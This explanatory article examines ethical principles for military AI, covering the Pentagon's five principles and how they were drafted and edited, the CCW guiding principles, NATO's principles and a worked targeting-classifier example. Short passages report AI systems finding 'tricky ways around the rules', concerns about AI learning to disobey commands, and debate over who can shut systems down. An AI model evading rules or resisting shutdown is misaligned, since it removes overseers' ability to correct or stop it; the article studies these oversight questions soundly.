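# Ethical principles for military AI and whether they cover long-term risks

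## What are ethical principles for military AI, and why were they adopted?

Ethical principles for military AI are short statements of how armed forces ought to develop, buy and use artificial intelligence. Defence ministries, alliances and diplomatic meetings have issued them since 2019. The best-known set comes from the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War), under which military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Most of these texts are soft law, which sets out expected conduct but, unlike binding rules such as treaties and statutes, creates no legal obligation.

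Some concerns about military AI are immediate, such as an image classifier mistaking a bus for a missile launcher. Others are long-term risks, meaning harms from more capable AI or from the cumulative adoption of AI. Examples include loss of control over an advanced system and human subordination, in which people carry out, or can no longer effectively refuse, what machine systems decide. Whether ethical principles can address these risks depends largely on what the principles cover, whom they bind and why governments wanted them.

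### What armed forces use AI for

Much military AI has no role in firing weapons. In the public summary of its 2018 AI strategy, the Department of Defense said it planned to use AI to predict when critical parts would fail, manage stocks of spares, warn crews of hidden dangers and streamline business processes. Office uses have kept growing, and in October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot programme that will use AI to manage classified and sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026). The 2018 strategy also included uses closer to combat, such as software that extracts information from imagery and generates options for commanders.

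Project Maven shows how one programme can move from the first kind of use towards the second. The Pentagon started it in April 2017 to apply machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, to drone surveillance footage. Google was the first technology partner, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, later took over and built a full command platform. According to Tom's Hardware, in *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026), operators now see yellow boxes around potential targets, blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and a tool that proposes a weapon and munition for each target. The director of the agency then in charge of Maven said it could make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. By September 2026 more than 100,000 personnel used the system, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven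 Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Newer tools are meant to be faster still, with software agents that would give commanders new target options within seconds (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*).

Manufacturers also build AI into weapons. Many drones in the Russia-Ukraine war carry software that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach, Mother Jones reported in *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). It is harder to establish how often weapons choose their own targets. Activists say drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but have not yet spread widely, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), and outsiders often cannot tell from public information how much a person contributed to a particular attack.

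### Weapons that select targets and software that recommends them

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition follows a 2012 Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. It includes weapons that a human supervises and could override, but not a remotely piloted drone whose operator picks the target and fires. The person who launches an autonomous weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where, as A News explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

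AI and autonomy are different things. The Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the Pentagon, explained the distinction at length in the supporting document to its *AI Principles*. Anti-radar munitions such as the Israeli Harpy can count as autonomous weapon systems without any AI. Sea Hunter, a US Navy vessel that hunts submarines, can have both but carries no weapons.

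A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action to a person who formally makes the decision. Maven is one example. Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

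The formal human decision may add little, however, if the person has no good basis for doubting the recommendation. In *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, Pfaff (2020) described how some US units in Iraq used software to find the safest route for convoys, based on reports of past attacks. It recommended a road on which an attack then killed American soldiers. Convoys had stopped using the road because it was among the most dangerous in the area, and the software came to rate it as safe because the lack of convoys meant there were no recent attacks. Pfaff, a professor at the US Army War College, also warned that people may come to favour machine judgments over human ones. This is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or without adequate checking.

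Governments disagree about how much a human must contribute when a weapon is autonomous. The United States requires appropriate human judgment, a standard it deliberately lets vary with the weapon and its use. Many states and campaigners prefer meaningful human control, under which a person must understand each use of force and be able to direct or stop it. Pfaff objected that the strictest versions demand more than ordinary weapons allow, since soldiers rarely have full awareness of a target area and cannot call back a bullet. The objection is fair about awareness but weaker on control, because a bullet follows a predictable path after a person aims and fires it, while an autonomous weapon may not.

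### What the law of war already required

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct in armed conflict and applies to all of these systems. Three of its rules matter most when forces choose targets. Distinction requires them to tell combatants and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to protect civilians.

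The Pentagon interprets these duties as falling only on people, as the Defense Innovation Board explained in an appendix. Under this interpretation, a machine does not have to judge whether its target is lawful, but the person using it must not do so if they expect excessive harm. A more sophisticated weapon may require more of that person, such as monitoring it or building in a mechanism that switches it off after a set time. Decision aids are also lawful, since the law requires commanders to decide in good faith on the information they have, and they have long relied on aerial reconnaissance and intelligence reports.

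Officials still wanted something more, partly because existing policy had a gap. Directive 3000.09 covered autonomy in weapons but not decision support or predictive analytics, where commercial firms were advancing quickly. In Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019), Paul Scharre, a specialist on autonomous weapons, said that the Department lacked a policy for AI across the broad range of its missions. (The article overstates the directive when it describes it as guaranteeing a human veto over any action in combat, since the directive contemplates weapons that engage targets with no further human input.) The law of war doesn't fill the gap either, because it governs armed conflict, and the Pentagon also uses AI in areas such as personnel decisions and maintenance.

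Another worry was that AI can behave unpredictably. Military testing assumes that a system will perform in the field roughly as it did in trials. Trials are a poorer guide to AI weapon systems, which the Board warned can be "non-deterministic, nonlinear, high-dimensional, probabilistic, and continually learning", as quoted in Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense*. Image classifiers had confused a turtle with a rifle, which a small child would not do. Danny Hillis, a Board member, recalled systems that found "very tricky ways around the rules" he had tried to impose on them, according to an account of the principles' launch held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Board also raised the possibility of a "flash war", in which opposing systems react to each other faster than people can intervene.

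Pfaff added a legal worry, the responsibility gap. The developer, manufacturer and operator may all do their jobs properly and the machine may still cause unjustified harm, in which case nobody is at fault. He argued that if this happens often enough, the rules will weaken, because norms don't last when no one is held accountable for breaking them. He conceded that people responsible for harm with conventional weapons are not always held to account either. But a state can correct that failure, he argued, whereas it is unclear what to do when no one has done wrong.

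The Board treated AI as only partly new. It said that AI leaves the applicable law, human responsibility and the fundamentals of engineering unchanged, and it regarded some of the differences as matters of degree. The Pentagon took a similar view in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, its announcement of the principles. It described its existing ethical framework as "technology-neutral and enduring" but said that AI raised new ambiguities and risks.

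### How the Pentagon's principles came about

Another, more practical reason was the Pentagon's trouble with its suppliers. In March 2018 the technology site Gizmodo revealed Google's work on Maven. By early April more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter of protest, according to *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018); later counts put the number at about 4,000. The signers wanted Google to cancel the project and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned, according to Fortune (2018), although Defense One later described mass resignations. Google's managers first tried to calm the staff by promising company principles, as Fortune (2018) reported in April. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract and pledged never to develop AI for weapons, according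 to *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019).

The Pentagon could not easily do without such firms, because private companies owned much of the data and intellectual property behind modern AI and employed most of the people who could build it. Klare concluded that defence leaders commissioned an ethics study because they feared more resistance of this kind, and were also responding to a public campaign for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. Josh Marcuse, the Board's executive director, agreed that published principles would ease suspicion in Silicon Valley. But he told Defense One that the request came from within the Department, and he compared the effort to the military's pioneering work on aviation safety standards.

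It is hard to say which motive weighed more. The 2018 AI strategy's promise of "guiding principles for using AI in a lawful and ethical manner" does not prove that the Pentagon would have acted without the protest. FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019) reports that the Deputy Secretary approved the classified version in June 2018, which was about two months after the protest letter.

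Long-term safety was a stated concern from the start. Brendan McCord, a Pentagon official in charge of machine learning, announced the project at a public meeting on 11 July 2018 and said the Department's focus would include "long-term and short-term AI safety" (quoted in C4ISRNET, *For DIUx the future of AI is more than JAIC*, 2018).

The task went to the Defense Innovation Board, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The Board's *AI Principles* describes a 15-month study that drew on more than 100 experts and almost 200 pages of public comments. The Board held closed expert meetings at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. It also held public listening sessions at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, but a government shutdown forced it to cancel the one planned for Harvard. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians scrutinized a draft.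 The Board also tested the principles in a tabletop exercise and in a classified session with a "red team", a group whose job is to find weaknesses.

The Board consulted people from well outside the defence industry, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark (both then at the AI company OpenAI), a policy adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross and an organiser from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Taking part did not imply endorsing the result. Some members of the public asked for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapon systems, but the Board did not recommend one. It wrote that the principles were meant neither to "gloss over contentious issues nor restrict the Department's capabilities". Klare saw the outcome as a middle course that opened the way to wider military use of AI while trying to reassure sceptics.

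The Board released its proposal on 31 October 2019. The Department could accept, modify or reject it, and adopted an edited version on 24 February 2020. *Responsible AI*, by the Department's AI office (CDAO), claims that the Department was the first military in the world to adopt such principles.

### Four kinds of instrument

Rules about military AI come in several legal forms, which differ in whom they bind and in who can undo them.

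| Instrument | Whom it binds | How it binds | Who can undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ministry's internal policy | The ministry's own personnel | As an order from above | The minister | The Pentagon's principles of 2020 |
| A political declaration between states | No one in law; endorsing governments in reputation | Through diplomatic pressure | Each government, for itself | The Political Declaration of 2023 |
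| A treaty or statute | States that join the treaty; persons and bodies under the statute | As law | States, under the treaty's terms; the legislature | The protocols on mines and blinding lasers |
| A company's terms of use | Customers who accept them | As a contract | The company, or both sides by agreement | Limits on military use of a commercial AI model |

The principles are voluntary in the sense that no law obliges a state to adopt or keep them. Within the Pentagon, however, they are departmental policy, which officers and engineers must follow as they would other instructions. Defense Secretary Mark Esper directed his chief information officer to adopt the five principles formally, as Air Force Times reported in *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*. A later secretary can withdraw the policy the same way. The principles themselves also give a foreign government,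 or a civilian injured in a strike, no legal claim if the Pentagon ignores them.

Section 238 of the 2019 US defence authorisation act made a senior official responsible for working on "appropriate ethical, legal and other policies" for AI. Congress thus made developing these policies a legal duty but let the Department of Defense decide their content.

A treaty body can also produce soft law. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 UN treaty whose 128 parties discuss autonomous weapons and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Its protocols on particular weapons are binding, but on autonomous weapons the parties had by 2021 only acknowledged a set of guiding principles from 2019, as Stern reported in *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack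 of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that at their Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, the parties gave a group of experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

Companies' rules also take two forms. Some, like Google's 2018 pledge, are promises about the company's own conduct. Others are terms of use, which go further because a military customer accepts them along with the product. Maven, for instance, has used Anthropic's AI model Claude. In early 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over the model's safety guardrails.

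The main instruments from 2019 to 2026 are as follows. REAIM is a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain.

- October 2019: Defense Innovation Board, *AI Principles*
- November 2019: CCW guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons systems
- February 2020: US Department of Defense, AI ethical principles
- October 2021: NATO, Principles of Responsible Use
- June 2022: UK Ministry of Defence, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*
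- January 2023: US Directive 3000.09, revised version
- February 2023: REAIM Call to Action, The Hague
- November 2023: Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, revised version
- September 2024: REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul
- January 2026: Pentagon AI strategy memorandum
- February 2026: outcome document of the third REAIM summit, A Coruña
- November 2026: CCW Review Conference mandate on autonomous weapons, Geneva

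## What do the Pentagon's five principles require?

The Pentagon's principles set goals for the people who design, test and use military AI. They contain no numerical limits and ban no particular use. They apply to AI of any scale, in business software as well as weapons. The Defense Innovation Board expected them to apply differently to different uses and accepted that some may override others depending on the context, but it did not rank them.

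The Department of Defense adopted a shorter text than the Board had proposed. It used the firmer "will" where the Board had mostly written "should". Other edits changed the substance of the principles.

| Principle | Board's proposal, 2019 | Department's text, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Human beings use appropriate judgment and answer for development, deployment, use and outcomes | Department personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and answer for development, deployment and use |
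| Equitable | Deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | Deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias |
| Traceable | Technical experts understand the technology, with methods, data and design open to audit | Relevant personnel understand the technology, with the same openness to audit |
| Reliable | A well-defined domain of use, and testing for safety, security and robustness throughout the life cycle | Well-defined uses, and testing for safety, security and effectiveness throughout the life cycle |
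| Governable | Ability to detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption, and "human or automated" shutdown after unintended escalatory or other behaviour | Ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to shut down systems after unintended behaviour |

### Responsible

The Board regarded AI systems as tools without legal or moral agency. Because such systems have no rights or duties, people must be responsible for what they do. Michael McQuade, a Board member and vice-president for research at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters at the launch, "You definitely can't say 'the machine screwed up, oh well'", according to Breaking Defense. This leaves open which person is responsible, so the Board divided responsibility into three layers, which apply before, during and after hostilities.

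The layer before hostilities covers everyone with authority over a system's requirements, design, purchase, testing and training. Their authority often overlaps, and the Board wanted each of them to feel ownership of the result. It observed that organisations often trace responsibility only after something has gone wrong, when it is too late, and urged contractors, programme managers and Pentagon leaders to think about responsibility from the start. It also pointed out that the US government indemnifies some defence suppliers against third-party claims, which may encourage them to take more risks in development.

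During hostilities, commanders and operators are responsible under the law of war, their rules of engagement and a command structure that sets out who controls what. The Board added that people can be responsible for a system only if they have appropriate information on how it behaves, relevant training and awareness of the situation. It compared this to consent, which must be voluntary, intentional and informed. The comparison fits operators less well than commanders who choose to use a system, because operators may be under orders and the Board itself treated the commander's choice as the voluntary one.

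After hostilities, the military can hold its members to account under the law of war and the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which is the criminal law of the US armed forces. The United States is also responsible, as a state, for any internationally wrongful act its forces commit. This partly addresses Pfaff's worry about a responsibility gap, since the state may have to answer for harm when no individual is at fault. But the act must still be wrongful under international law, and harm from an unforeseeable malfunction may not qualify.

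The Department's edits changed both who is responsible and what they are responsible for. Replacing "human beings" with "DoD personnel" turned a general moral statement into an instruction to people whom the Department can command. The new wording does not clearly cover an engineer at a software company, although the Board had included contractors when it discussed the first layer. The newsletter item *Ethics for an Automated Army* nevertheless lists contractors among those to whom the principles apply.

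The Department of Defense also added "care" and removed "outcomes". These edits shift the emphasis from results to conduct. A commander who used appropriate judgment and care would satisfy the adopted wording even if the result was terrible, although the law of war and military law would still apply. The Department gave no reason for the edits when it announced the principles. It may have wanted to narrow responsibility, or thought that responsibility for "use" already included the results.

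### Appropriate human judgment

The phrase "appropriate levels of judgment" comes from Directive 3000.09, which requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. A commander might exercise judgment earlier, such as when deciding where to use a weapon, for how long and against what kind of target.

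The directive also requires senior officials to review and approve certain autonomous weapons. As the Board explained, however, it does not cover unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, or mines. It therefore excludes a Navy mine that waits on the seabed for a submarine, although such a mine too acts without a person's intervention.

The United States defended the word "appropriate" at a CCW meeting in 2016, in a statement that the Board quoted at length. It said that there was no "one-size-fits-all" level of human judgment, because weapons vary greatly with their purpose and setting. The right level would depend on:

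- what functions the weapon performs
- how the operator interacts with it, including the means of controlling it
- the environment, such as how close civilians are
- how far the weapon's operating parameters are likely to change
- the type of risk
- the mission's objective

The delegation added that engineers would keep inventing new technology, which also called for a flexible standard.

The argument that the standard should vary is persuasive. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles over open sea has seconds to react and few civilians nearby, so requiring a person to approve each shot would defeat its purpose. Letting a weapon circling a town fire without that approval would be reckless. But a standard can vary and still have a minimum, and the United States did not set one. The Pentagon decides what is appropriate, so outsiders cannot easily show that a given weapon breaches the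 standard. Critics made a similar complaint when the Department applied the phrase to AI in general. The requirement for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" is "open to numerous interpretations", according to The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020).

The Board worked from the 2012 version of the directive. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 but kept the standard of appropriate human judgment. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered a further update within 90 days and a review every year. It is unclear whether the Department has issued that update. Its separate guidance on targeting already describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military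 Targets*.

### Equitable

Most sets of AI principles use the word "fairness". The Board avoided it because the Pentagon tries to deter opponents by keeping an unfair advantage. The Board also thought the principle might apply more to office uses than to combat, where the Pentagon intends to harm its adversaries.

Its main examples therefore concern staff and benefits. Software that helps choose whom to promote learns from past promotions and may repeat their biases. Software that predicts misconduct may lead a superior to mistreat someone who has done nothing wrong. The Board cited a 2016 ruling against Idaho, which had used an automated formula to allocate benefits to adults with developmental disabilities. The formula relied on flawed data and produced disproportionate results for different groups, and the state had kept it secret from the recipients. The Board was not certain that the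 formula counted as AI. For similar tools in the Department, the Board recommended checks on where data comes from, limits on how long personal data is kept, and a way for staff to dispute an evaluation.

This principle covers only unintended bias. The Board wanted targeting systems to be deliberately biased towards enemy combatants and away from civilians.

The Department changed "avoid" to "minimize", which is more realistic. The Board itself noted that every system has some bias because people choose its data and measures of success. More importantly, the Department also dropped the reference to harm to persons. The Board's wording gave designers a reason to look first at biases that hurt people. The adopted wording treats all unintended bias alike, whether it misroutes spare parts or, in an example from Breaking Defense, misclassifies innocent civilians as legitimate targets.

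### Traceable

Traceability mostly requires records. The Board wanted the Department to receive a system's design documents and information about its data during development. It recommended "datasheets for datasets", standard forms on which a dataset's creators record how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, whom or what it covers, and when people should stop using it. A buyer could see from such a form, for instance, that the training images for a vehicle detector all came from one desert in summer.

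The Board wanted logs of who used a deployed system and for what purpose. These would help catch off-label use, in which people apply a tool to a job it was not built for, and would support the principle of responsibility. Systems that keep learning are harder to trace, because engineers cannot follow every piece of data that has shaped them. The Board suggested automatically testing these systems on hypothetical cases and keeping the answers as a history of how they behave. Reviews after each mission are another option, but small systems at the front may not have room to store the data.

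The Department strengthened this principle in one respect. The Board had required only "technical experts" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, but the adopted text refers to "relevant personnel", which can include the commanders and operators who rely on it.

Neither version requires a system to explain its individual outputs. The Board discussed explanation under reliability, saying it may be needed to build trust, at least in the near term. It thought the level of explanation should depend on the mission, with more where lives are at stake and perhaps none where nobody's life, well-being or property is at risk.

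### Reliable

Developers must state what a system is for, and testers must check that it is safe and works for that purpose throughout its life. The Board used the term "domain of use" for a system's purpose and setting together. It said the Pentagon should test AI as it has long tested other systems, but acknowledged that existing methods often fall short.

Some systems keep learning after they enter service, which makes them harder to test. Even testing a "frozen" model, which has stopped learning, requires new techniques, and a model that keeps changing needs checks while it is running. The Board warned that continued learning could complicate the legal reviews that weapons must pass, presumably because reviewers would have no fixed design to approve.

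Decision aids can also be hard to test. A tool that makes predictions from a constant stream of new data may have no "ground truth", meaning no known correct answer to compare its output against. If a tool estimates that a building is probably a command post and nobody ever finds out what the building was, testers can't use that estimate to judge whether the tool works.

The Pentagon often layers AI tools so that one processes the output of another, and the combination may fail even if each tool passes its own tests. The Board wanted testers to examine such combinations but conceded that doing so adequately "may in fact be impossible", because there are too many possible situations to test or simulate.

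The Department kept most of the Board's wording but replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness". Robustness usually means that a system keeps working when conditions change or someone tries to fool it, while effectiveness means that it does its job. A classifier could be highly effective on clear days but fail in fog or against simple camouflage. The words "safety" and "security", which remain, may cover some of these failures, but the adopted text no longer explicitly requires testers to look for them.

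### Governable

The Board changed this principle at the meeting where it approved the report. The draft called for systems that could detect and avoid unintended harm and "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that behaved in unintended ways. Breaking Defense pointed out that this seemed to require AI to diagnose its own faults and shut down whatever was causing them, which the systems of the time could not do. A Google vice-president on the Board said the draft already allowed a person to switch a system off, but that fellow member Danny Hillis "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there". The final wording was "human or automated disengagement or deactivation".

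The word "or" means that designers could give a person a switch, have simple software with fixed rules monitor the less predictable AI, or install hardware that makes certain actions physically impossible. Old fighter planes had hardware of this kind, which stopped the machine guns from firing while a propeller blade was in the way. McQuade said that the wording doesn't specify whether a human, an automated system without AI or another AI controls the off switch. The principle therefore includes the word Hillis wanted but doesn't guarantee that a person could always intervene.

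It makes sense to allow automatic shutdown, because a person may be too slow or may have lost contact with the system. But a fixed rule catches only the faults its designers expected, while an attentive operator may notice something nobody had thought of. Requiring human *and* automated shutdown would have combined these strengths, but would have excluded weapons that operate out of contact.

In a footnote, the Board asked whether people should be able to disable every AI system completely, but it was reluctant to require this. It noted that the Pentagon already has weapons without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a stricter standard for AI could constrain the Pentagon. The Board chose its wording with this in mind, although it acknowledged that concerns about AI learning to disobey commands were "not unreasonable".

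The Board wanted designers not only to fit a switch but also to catalogue the ways a system could fail, including through enemy manipulation, changes the system makes to itself and poor teamwork between people and machines. It also wanted them to isolate parts of complex systems so that a fault does not spread. In high-risk uses, a system should detect when it has left its domain of use and either ask a human operator for guidance or stop. This matters because, according to the Board, people cannot be "in the loop" all the time, given the scale of the interactions, the time and the cost.

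Interrupting a machine that is still learning may distort what it learns. The Board cited research that found that software agents that learn by trial and reward can learn to behave optimally despite interruptions from operators. But it still described safe interruption as "no easy task" and asked for more research.

The Department then removed "human or automated". The adopted wording is close to the draft that Hillis had objected to, and it does not specify who or what disengages the system. The Department also removed "human beings" from the first principle, so the word "human" no longer appears in any of the five. The principles still refer to people as "personnel", and Directive 3000.09 still refers to human judgment for weapons. But for AI outside weapons, including decision-support systems, the adopted principles do not require that a person be able to stop the system.

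The Department also dropped the word "escalatory" and replaced "harm or disruption" with "consequences". The new terms are broader and still include escalation, but they no longer direct designers' attention to it.

### How the principles were meant to become practice

The Board warned that ethics cannot be "bolted on" after engineers have built a system. It made twelve recommendations on how to put the principles into effect:

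- **Oversight:** issue the principles formally, set up a steering committee that reports to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, and have the Joint AI Center (the Pentagon's AI office at the time) assess whether the Department is implementing them properly.
- **People:** develop AI engineering as a discipline, and train staff from junior ranks to senior leaders.
- **Testing and risk:** create benchmarks that include comparisons with human performance, improve test methods, make AI results easier to reproduce, and classify uses of AI by their ethical, safety and legal risks.
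- **Research:** study how AI affects competition and deterrence, fund university work on AI safety, and hold an annual conference with outside participants.

The classification of risks would have done the most to make the principles precise, because their wording is the same for a tool that forecasts demand for spare parts and for one that recommends targets. The Board wanted the Department to adopt mature technology quickly where the risks are low, and to apply more scrutiny where the technology is immature or the consequences are serious. But all the oversight would come from inside the Department, and the Board did not propose an independent body with the power to stop a project.

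The next major step came in May 2021, when the Deputy Secretary reaffirmed the principles in a memorandum on responsible AI. The Department of Defense (2021) organised the work under six headings, which it called tenets:

1. Governance, with oversight both across the Department and within each of its components.
2. Warfighter trust, through training and through testing that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users.
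3. The product and acquisition life cycle, with tools and guidance for managing risk as the Department buys and maintains AI.
4. Requirements validation, which means writing responsible AI into the formal requirements for new systems.
5. A wider ecosystem of allies, companies, universities and other agencies.
6. A workforce with the necessary skills.

Requirements validation could affect products most directly. A programme office usually holds software suppliers to its requirements, so a supplier must meet any principle written into them as a testable condition. A general commitment to reliability is much harder to enforce.

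The memorandum also created a working council with representatives from the military services and other parts of the Department, including the inspector general and the office for operational testing. The council had 90 days to write an initial plan and 150 days to finish it, with timelines and, "as applicable", metrics. The Department published the finished plan, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, in June 2022, about eight months after that deadline. It assigned tasks under the same six headings to particular offices. In November 2023 the Department's new AI office, CDAO, released a toolkit that takes project teams through questions and assessments at each stage of a system's life.

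Guidance of this kind can change what a team does. *Ethics for an Automated Army* describes a case in which ethics guidelines led a team to realise that its software for reading X-rays could deny critical care to patients with certain rare conditions. The team then tested the model on rare types of image. The case shows that a structured set of questions can reveal a fault that doesn't show up in average accuracy. But it is a single medical example, and doctors can often confirm a diagnosis later, whereas people who use targeting software may never find out whether a destroyed vehicle was military.

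### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, an air force wants to use a classifier that scans drone imagery for military objects. It flags 95 of every 100 military objects (95% sensitivity) and ignores 95 of every 100 non-military objects (95% specificity). It scans 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military.

| | Military | Not military | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
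| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 590 objects, but only 95 are military, so about 16% of the flags are correct. This share is low because civilian objects outnumber military ones by 99 to 1, and even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. To make 90% of the flags correct without changing the sensitivity, the developers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

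The principle of reliability would help most here, because the air force would have to define the tool's use and test the tool within it, which should expose the problem. If half the objects in the test images were military, 95% of the flags would be right and the tool would look excellent. In a test that reflected the real setting, only 16% would be right. But the principle sets no minimum accuracy. The tool may be very useful to analysts who only want to know where to look first, because it cuts 10,000 objects to 590 and misses only five military ones. Using those 590 as a list of targets would be disastrous. The principle leaves the air force to decide which of these uses the tool is for.

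Traceability would require records of the training data, design and methods behind the tool. It would also require the relevant personnel to understand the tool appropriately, which should include knowing that only about one flag in six is right. An operator told only that the tool is "95% accurate" could easily believe that 95% of its flags are right. Traceability would not require the software to explain why it flagged a particular truck.

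Under the principle of responsibility, Department personnel would have to use judgment and care and would remain answerable for using the tool. The principle sets no standard for how thoroughly they must check its flags. Checking all 590 would take an analyst almost ten hours at one minute each or just under 50 minutes at five seconds each, and the Department could call either pace appropriate.

What the equity principle requires depends on how the 495 false flags are distributed. If 400 of them were one type of farm truck that rarely appeared in the training images, the developers would have to take steps to reduce the bias. If the errors were spread evenly over all kinds of civilian object, there might be no bias to correct, even though the tool would still have flagged 495 of these objects.

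The principle of governability would require the air force to have a way to detect unintended behaviour and switch the tool off. This safeguard should apply if snow fell and the false flags rose from 495 to 2,000. It probably would not apply to the original 495, because testing had predicted them.

An order to strike all 590 objects would be hard to reconcile with "judgment and care", but the principles do not expressly forbid it. The law of war does, because a commander who knows that five in six flags are wrong cannot rely on a flag alone to distinguish a military object from a civilian one.

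## How do other sets of principles differ, and what do they leave open?

NATO's principles and the Political Declaration of 2023 reuse whole phrases from the Pentagon's principles, while the United Kingdom wrote its own text and the parties to the CCW worked separately. The sets differ in what they cover and in how they describe the human role, but they leave many of the same questions open.

### The CCW guiding principles

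In November 2019 the parties to the CCW adopted eleven guiding principles, which a group of governmental experts had worked on since 2018. They concern emerging technologies "in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", so they do not cover decision-support systems or office software. In brief:

- (a) The law of war applies fully to all weapon systems, including autonomous ones.
- (b) Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.
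- (c) Interaction between people and machines should ensure lawful use, and how much is needed depends on the weapon and the operational context.
- (d) States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible human chain of command.
- (e) States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon.
- (f) States should consider physical security, cyber-security and the risk that the weapons spread, including to terrorist groups.
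- (g) Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment.
- (h) States should consider using the technology to uphold compliance with the law of war.
- (i) Policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology.
- (j) Discussions and policies should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
- (k) The CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue.

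Several of these principles settle points that nobody had disputed. In *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), written for Article 36, a British group that scrutinises weapons, Richard Moyes observed that no state had denied that the law of war applied. He thought that principle (a) rebutted a position nobody held and drew attention away from human rights law, which matters when police or soldiers use weapons outside armed conflict. Principle (e) repeats a duty that many states already have under the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

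Moyes also objected to principle (h), which the United States had championed. He argued that commanders do not need new technology to comply with the law, because they can always choose not to attack. As an argument against the technology, this overlooks commanders who may have to fire, for example to defend a convoy, when a more accurate weapon could spare civilians. But Moyes accepted that new weapons may reduce risks compared with older ones. He wanted the principle to make that comparison explicit, which would have required states to admit that their existing weapons cause a problem.

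Moyes's more serious criticism concerned principles (b) and (d). An institution may authorise a weapon with so much freedom of action that its commander is formally accountable for what it does but not reasonably responsible for it. Whereas Pfaff's responsibility gap arises when everyone has done their job properly, Moyes blamed management, because somebody chose to authorise the weapon on those terms. He feared that armed forces would gradually get used to such arrangements, until nobody was accountable or responsible. The principles require a human chain of command but do not address how much a commander must be able to foresee.

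He was more hopeful about principle (g). The law of war assesses attacks one at a time, whereas a risk assessment could also include the cumulative harm from using a type of weapon for years. But the principle doesn't require states to include that harm.

The text presents the principles as guidance for the experts' further work, but France and Germany promoted them through a diplomatic group, the Alliance for Multilateralism, as a political declaration of "11 Principles". Moyes noted that this let the two governments argue that they had delivered the declaration they had promised, although the principles themselves had not changed.

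### NATO's six principles

NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Like the Pentagon's principles, they apply to every type of AI application. NATO also took the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from the Pentagon's text.

The allies also made changes. Lawfulness became a separate principle, which includes human rights law where it applies. The second principle requires "clear human responsibility", whereas the Pentagon's version refers only to its own personnel. AI must be "appropriately understandable", and testers must check its robustness, which the Pentagon had replaced with effectiveness. Governability includes "appropriate human-machine interaction", an explicit reference to people of the kind that the Pentagon had removed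 from this principle. But NATO mentions deactivation only as an example of the steps an ally should be able to take when a system misbehaves.

NATO's principles are a baseline for allies, some of which already had their own. In October 2022, NATO defence ministers agreed to create a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board. NATO announced that the Board's first task would be to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. The Board is a forum of member states, so the governments that use the systems also oversee the principles.

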